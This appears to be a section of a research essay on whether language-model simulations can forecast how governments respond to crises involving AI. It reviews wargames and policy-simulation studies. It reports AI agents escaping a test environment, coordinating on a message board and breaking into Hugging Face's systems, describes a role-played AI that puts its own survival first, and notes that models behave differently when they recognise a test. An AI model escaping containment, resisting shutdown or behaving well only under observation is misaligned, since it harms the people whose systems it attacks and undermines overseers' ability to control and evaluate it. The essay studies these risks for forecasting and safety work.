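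Other studies of multiple agents answer different questions. *FutureSim* (2026) ran several copies of DeepSeek v3.2 together and found anecdotal signs that each predicted slightly better than it did alone, but all the copies acted as forecasters, not as participants in the events. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asks a model to predict what it will do while playing a particular person in a trust game, then has it play the game. This can show whether the model's role-play matches its own predictions, but a match wouldn't make either one a good prediction of a real person's behavior.

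To compare the two methods fairly, a researcher would give the same model the same information about unresolved disputes, such as strikes, takeovers and trade negotiations. In one version, the model would estimate the probability of each outcome directly. In the other, separate agents would play the parties many times, and the researcher would count how often each outcome occurred. Both versions should use the same amount of computing, since combining several attempts also improves a direct forecast.

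The researcher should also check whether the counts can be read as probabilities. A count of 70 strikes in 100 simulated negotiations is a good forecast only if about 70% of real disputes with similar simulated counts end in a strike. The count can depend on settings that have nothing to do with the dispute, such as the model's temperature.

A third version could have the direct forecaster read the simulated negotiations before it answers. This might work better than counting outcomes, because the forecast could include a possibility the forecaster had missed without relying on how often that possibility appeared in the simulations.

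The test would need far more than eight disputes. If direct forecasts picked the right outcome 50% of the time and simulations 62%, it would need about 270 disputes to detect the difference reliably, assuming the two methods' mistakes were unrelated. It would need fewer if the two methods tended to get the same disputes wrong.

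## What can simulated agents tell us about crises that involve AI?

Governments have hardly any record of dealing with AI systems that have escaped human control, so forecasters have few past cases on which to base predictions or against which to check simulations. Most of the evidence on how officials might behave comes from exercises in which people act out such a crisis.

### People playing AI crises

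Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it internally, and they usually sided with their home country. The side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down usually needed a government to step in, and deception was common even after teams signed them. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

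These patterns come from structured interviews with the game's three lead facilitators, which are less precise than a count of what happened in each game. The design also made some of the patterns likely, because the game puts four or more states and companies into something like a race and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that people with only public information probably have a flawed picture of what AI developers are doing. They also found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

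*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which covers a single emergency and was run four times over two months in 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

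What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players thought a government could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, but they found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. After learning that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back at it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They found it hard to judge the AI's motives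 because it never communicated with them.

Smith and colleagues call these results an initial view and say that judging which policies are best would take many more runs. They changed the scenario slightly between runs. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run, so a difference between officials and the other players could come from the players themselves or from the revised scenario.

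RAND's organisers decided in advance what the AI would do, but in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, a person plays the AI. Adler, an AI researcher who took the role, says he first rolled dice to determine his character's values. He got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests if the two conflicted. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, a limit that applies to any human player.

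All three exercises used human players. It isn't clear that anyone has since had language models play the same scenarios under the same conditions, so how closely models would match those players is an open question.

### Carrying simulation errors into a forecast

If an analyst had language models play the RAND scenario 1,000 times to forecast what the US government would do, the faults seen in simulated polls and wargames would affect the forecast in different ways.

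Homogenisation would narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose the evidence in the first turn suggested a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that a rogue AI was, and a 20% chance that terrorists were. Real councils would probably disagree about which possibility to act on, but simulated councils might all act on the most likely one. Every run would then show a confrontation with China, and the analyst might see no reason to prepare for cooperation.

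Caricature would make simulated governments too consistent. The Intelligence Rising facilitators report that elections disrupted American strategy, while China was generally more consistent in dealing with risk. This difference may be real, or it may reflect how the players imagined the two governments. A model trained on similar commentary could exaggerate it. The model might also give each adviser the textbook position of their department, and so fail to simulate a defence secretary who argues against using force.

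Differences between simulated and human choices can also compound over a long crisis, as they may have in the student wargames. A model that has an independent 80% chance of matching each human choice will match ten in a row only 11% of the time. These differences harm the forecast if they keep going in the same direction, for example towards more severe action. In the *AI 2027* exercise, each half-hour round covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. A simulated government that was too slow in one round would face a stronger AI in the next, even if it behaved realistically from then on.

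The game's objectives and menus could also affect the level of escalation, as League and Dawson suspected in their War on the Rocks article on simulated nuclear crises. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested the effect of rules more directly by having seven models play a simple three-player game under five rules for allocating losses, with everything else held constant. The rules affected how safely the models behaved. The players couldn't communicate or form coalitions, so we can infer little about how large the effect would be in a diplomatic crisis. Still, the result is a reason for analysts to vary the rules of their own games. If the objectives "protect American lives" and "contain the AI" lead to very different levels of force, analysts should report both results instead of averaging them.

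### What 1,000 runs are worth

Extra runs, like extra respondents in a synthetic poll, don't remove the model's bias. Suppose the analyst wants to know how many days the government would take to shut down the infected data centres. Each run typically misses the true answer by 10 days, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5. The number of runs with independent errors that would give an equally accurate average is:

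effective number = runs ÷ (1 + (runs − 1) × correlation)

For 1,000 runs, this is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 2.

This is because each error has a part that all the runs share and a part that differs from run to run. An error of 10 days has a square of 100, and a correlation of 0.5 means the shared part accounts for half of that. Averaging 1,000 runs shrinks the other half from 50 to 0.05 but leaves the shared 50 unchanged. The average will typically be wrong by √50.05, or about 7 days. The average of two independent runs would be about as accurate, since √(100 ÷ 2) is also about 7.

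The analyst can only see how much the runs differ from each other. A standard calculation from those differences would give a margin of error of less than half a day.

| Runs | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many runs there are, the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

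The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and comparing the runs can't reveal the true value, because a mistake that affects them all equally doesn't make them differ. Estimating it would require real outcomes, or at least games with human players, from many different crises. Adding models from other companies would help only if they made different mistakes, and in synthetic polls and the student wargames, models' errors or choices were often similar.

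The effective number measures how well the runs estimate an average or a probability. An analyst looking for ways events could unfold may still find many more than two among 1,000 runs.

### When one of the players is an AI

In Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game, the AI weapon's misfire was a fixed event, like the AI attack in RAND's scenario. An analyst could instead let a language model control the AI's actions. The model would then be an example of what the analyst wants to study, so it wouldn't need to resemble a person. Panda and Reddie object in War on the Rocks (2026) that games between models provide data only about models, but that isn't a drawback when the analyst is studying an AI.

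A language model in a simulated crisis is a real example of how an AI behaves only if it acts as itself. A model told to play "a rogue AI" may imitate film villains, which are common in its training text. Researchers would learn more by giving the model the task, tools and permissions that a working AI agent would have, and recording what it does.

A real incident shows what such a study might need to include. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part.

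Even if all the attackers used the board, at most about a third of its other 667 users joined the attack. This doesn't prove that the messages persuaded anyone, because agents that reached the board earlier may have differed in other ways. But a researcher who tested one agent at a time could have missed the difference.

The paper models the incident as a mean field game, in which each member of a large population responds to the population's overall behavior. It treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and examines which rules would prevent the feared outcome from being an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

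For example, suppose joining an attack is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of agents that join, minus a penalty of 4. If everyone joins, each agent gains 6 points, so a mass attack is an equilibrium. If nobody joins, a lone attacker in a large population would lose about 4 points, so peace is also an equilibrium. Raising the penalty above 10, perhaps through better monitoring, would leave peace as the only equilibrium. That conclusion would hold for any agents that could gain at most 10 points from attacking, so it might still hold for a new model.

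Findings about how a particular model behaves may not hold for newer versions. For this reason, *Institutional Red-Teaming* limits its results to the seven model versions it tested and calls for repeated certification. An analyst who tests a current model to prepare for a crisis two years away is studying a predecessor of the AI that will be involved.

Models may also act differently if they recognise a test, as they did when Chupilkin told them that he was testing their alignment. His result doesn't show how often they notice an unannounced test, but a simulated crisis with tidy roles and numbered turns is fairly easy to recognise as one. If an AI behaves well in such a simulation, that is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real crisis. Bad behaviour is probably more informative, but a model might act recklessly in an obvious game because it treats the game as fiction.

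Since nobody knows what values a future AI will have, an analyst could simulate several possibilities separately, much as the dice do in the *AI 2027* exercise, and then combine the results:

chance of conflict = Σ (chance of each set of values × chance of conflict given those values)

Suppose conflict breaks out in 5% of runs with a cooperative AI and 60% of runs with one that puts its own survival first. If there is a 30% chance that the AI will put its own survival first, the overall chance of conflict is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60%, or 21.5%. If there is only a 10% chance, it falls to 10.5%. The forecast roughly halves even though nothing in the simulation has changed, so the analyst has to justify the probability of each kind of AI with other evidence.

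Simulating the human roles would also remain a problem. If the simulated officials always shut down an infected data centre within an hour, the simulation would not show how the AI would act against slower officials, even if the AI were perfectly realistic.

### How much evidence should officials demand?

Matlin worries about wargames in which a language model both chooses what an actor attempts and adjudicates, meaning that it decides what happens as a result. He names five failure modes. In a simulated version of the RAND crisis, they might look like this:

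| Failure mode | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to confront China cite the simulation as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that a shutdown fails, and nobody can tell why |
| Role collapse | The advisers from different departments all start to reason like the same assistant |
| Escalation through adjudication | The players choose a limited cyber operation, and the adjudicating model has it start a war |
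| Failure of strategic imagination | No run includes a response outside the standard ones |

For these reasons, he demands an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For now, he would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that may influence decisions. For instance, a ministry could give its AI adviser forged evidence that China was behind the attack and see whether the adviser questions it.

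His standard makes sense for a forecast that the government would cooperate with China in 30% of cases, because an official can't easily check that figure. It seems too strict for a simulation that reveals a missing telephone number in an emergency plan, which anyone can confirm by reading the plan.

There is little public research on such systems. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, nearly all of them research papers, and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world tasks, and seven used substitutes such as the board game *Diplomacy*.

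The true number of real-world papers is probably higher than the five Pozniak and Sania found. Their five include Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game and Rivera and colleagues' escalation games, but leave out Shrivastava and colleagues' study of inconsistent military advice and Payne's nuclear crisis simulations, both from the same period. Pozniak and Sania searched titles and abstracts for relevant terms and reviewed 1,370 candidates with help from language models. They also checked a sample of 500 papers that the search had rejected and found no relevant ones. But if they drew the sample at random, that result is still compatible with up to 0.6% of all the rejected papers, or about 470, being relevant. They also note that governments may hold classified evaluations.

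Even a much larger number would be a small part of the field. Pozniak and Sania give a convincing reason for the shortage. The best test data would be records of real negotiations, which governments are least willing to release. Public tests therefore tend to use simplified games with one or two measures of success. These can fail to measure whether an agreement lasts or whether the negotiators came to trust each other.

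Pozniak and Sania would divide foreign-policy work into smaller tasks, such as mapping the actors in a crisis and their constraints, or spotting signs of escalation and linking each one to evidence. An accountable person would make the final judgement. Researchers would compare people working alone, a model working alone, and the two together. This is more practical than testing whether a model is good at diplomacy in general. However, passing each small test wouldn't show that the model can predict what a government will do, because that depends on how the parts interact.

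### Comparing AI policies by simulation

Simulations can also compare policies that might prevent harm from AI. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* for three harms that generative AI could cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. These harms develop more slowly than a cyberattack, but the same method could be used to compare policies for preventing a crisis.

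Members of the public had suggested actions, such as having publishers disclose their use of AI, and rated how much they supported them. For political manipulation there were 31 actions, which can form 2³¹, or just over two billion, combinations. To assess a combination, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as though those actions were in force. A model adjusted to match public ratings then scored how serious and how widespread the harm was before and after. The total score was:

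score = α × reduction in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Barnett and colleagues estimated the costs themselves. The weights α, β and γ reflect a policymaker's priorities. Seriousness counted for 65% of the harm score and reach for 35%. If seriousness fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale and reach fell from 4 to 3.5, the harm score would fall by 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.825. A genetic algorithm searched for high-scoring combinations by repeatedly keeping the best and mixing them to produce new ones.

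With equal weights, the search picked only a few cheap and popular actions. When reducing harm had the most weight, it picked many more. This can show policymakers how much their priorities affect which actions are picked, but it doesn't show that any of the actions would work. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. The model that rewrites a story also determines how well the policy works in it, so a policy that only sounds effective can get a high score.

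Searching through many combinations makes this worse. If 1,000 equally good combinations differed in score only because of random errors, the top scorer would usually beat the average by more than three times the typical error. Barnett and colleagues sensibly offer the results as a starting point for deliberation and further study, since later tests can weed out policies that scored well by chance.

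### Finding gaps before a crisis

Simulations are most useful when people can check what they produce. RAND needed at least ten people for each run, and its four runs took two months. Language models could play thousands of variations, such as ones where the attacker is identified on the second day or the tenth, or where banks fail before hospitals. Analysts could then pick the few that differed most from existing plans and have people play those. Smith and colleagues intend to rerun the crisis with changes such as identifying the attacker sooner, and trial runs with models could help them decide which changes to try first.

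Models can also give officials practice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes games by a joint team from the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. Intelligence officers try out AI assistants in simulated versions of their future work, where mistakes do little harm. In a simulated crisis with an AI opponent, a model could play that opponent, as one played Russia for Wolfe. Officials could learn that two agencies each expect the other to call the power companies, even if the opponent's moves aren't the most likely ones.

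The RAND exercise shows the kinds of gaps such practice can reveal. Players realised they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down particular machines without shutting them all down. They wanted an established channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

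When a simulated council runs into one of these problems, officials can check whether their plan deals with it, even if the council was unrealistic. A false alarm wastes some of their time, but a gap that doesn't show up in any run is more dangerous, because a plan that has passed 1,000 simulations may look complete.

The simulations are also better run before a crisis than during one. One RAND group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed for a response, and it could compromise a government's simulation software too. Pozniak and Sania warn that when ministries and allies rely on the same suppliers or similar models, they may all fail at once. In an AI crisis, the model advising a government could even be a version of the one attacking it.

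### A test on a real incident

The Hugging Face break-in could help test whether simulated officials behave like real ones. To prevent leakage, researchers would use an open model released before July 2026, give it no internet access, and brief it only with documents that predate the real officials' decisions. Separate agents would then play the relevant agencies, lawmakers and companies.

Before running any simulations, the researchers would write down questions with clear answers, such as whether a regulator opened a formal investigation within 90 days or whether any government restricted similar tests. People who didn't know the outcome should choose the questions and documents, because someone who knew it could easily give it away through their choices.

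The share of runs in which each event occurs would serve as the forecast. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the simulation gave an investigation an 80% chance and new restrictions a 30% chance, and only the investigation happened. Its score would be (0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 2, or 0.065. Forecasting 50% for every event would score 0.25. The simulation should also have to beat a direct forecast from the same frozen model and a simple estimate based on what governments did after earlier large hacks.

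One incident would not be enough. If the errors on ten questions about the same government's response had a correlation of 0.5, those questions would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Accurate forecasts of the response to a break-in would also be weak evidence of accuracy after an attack that had killed people, when officials would be under much more pressure.

Researchers could therefore archive a model every few months and decide in advance which kinds of AI incident would trigger a test. When one occurred, they would write the briefing that day and record the simulation's forecasts before officials acted. RAND's format takes only two hours, so former officials could play from the same briefing that week. The researchers could later see whether the people or the models came closer to what the government did.
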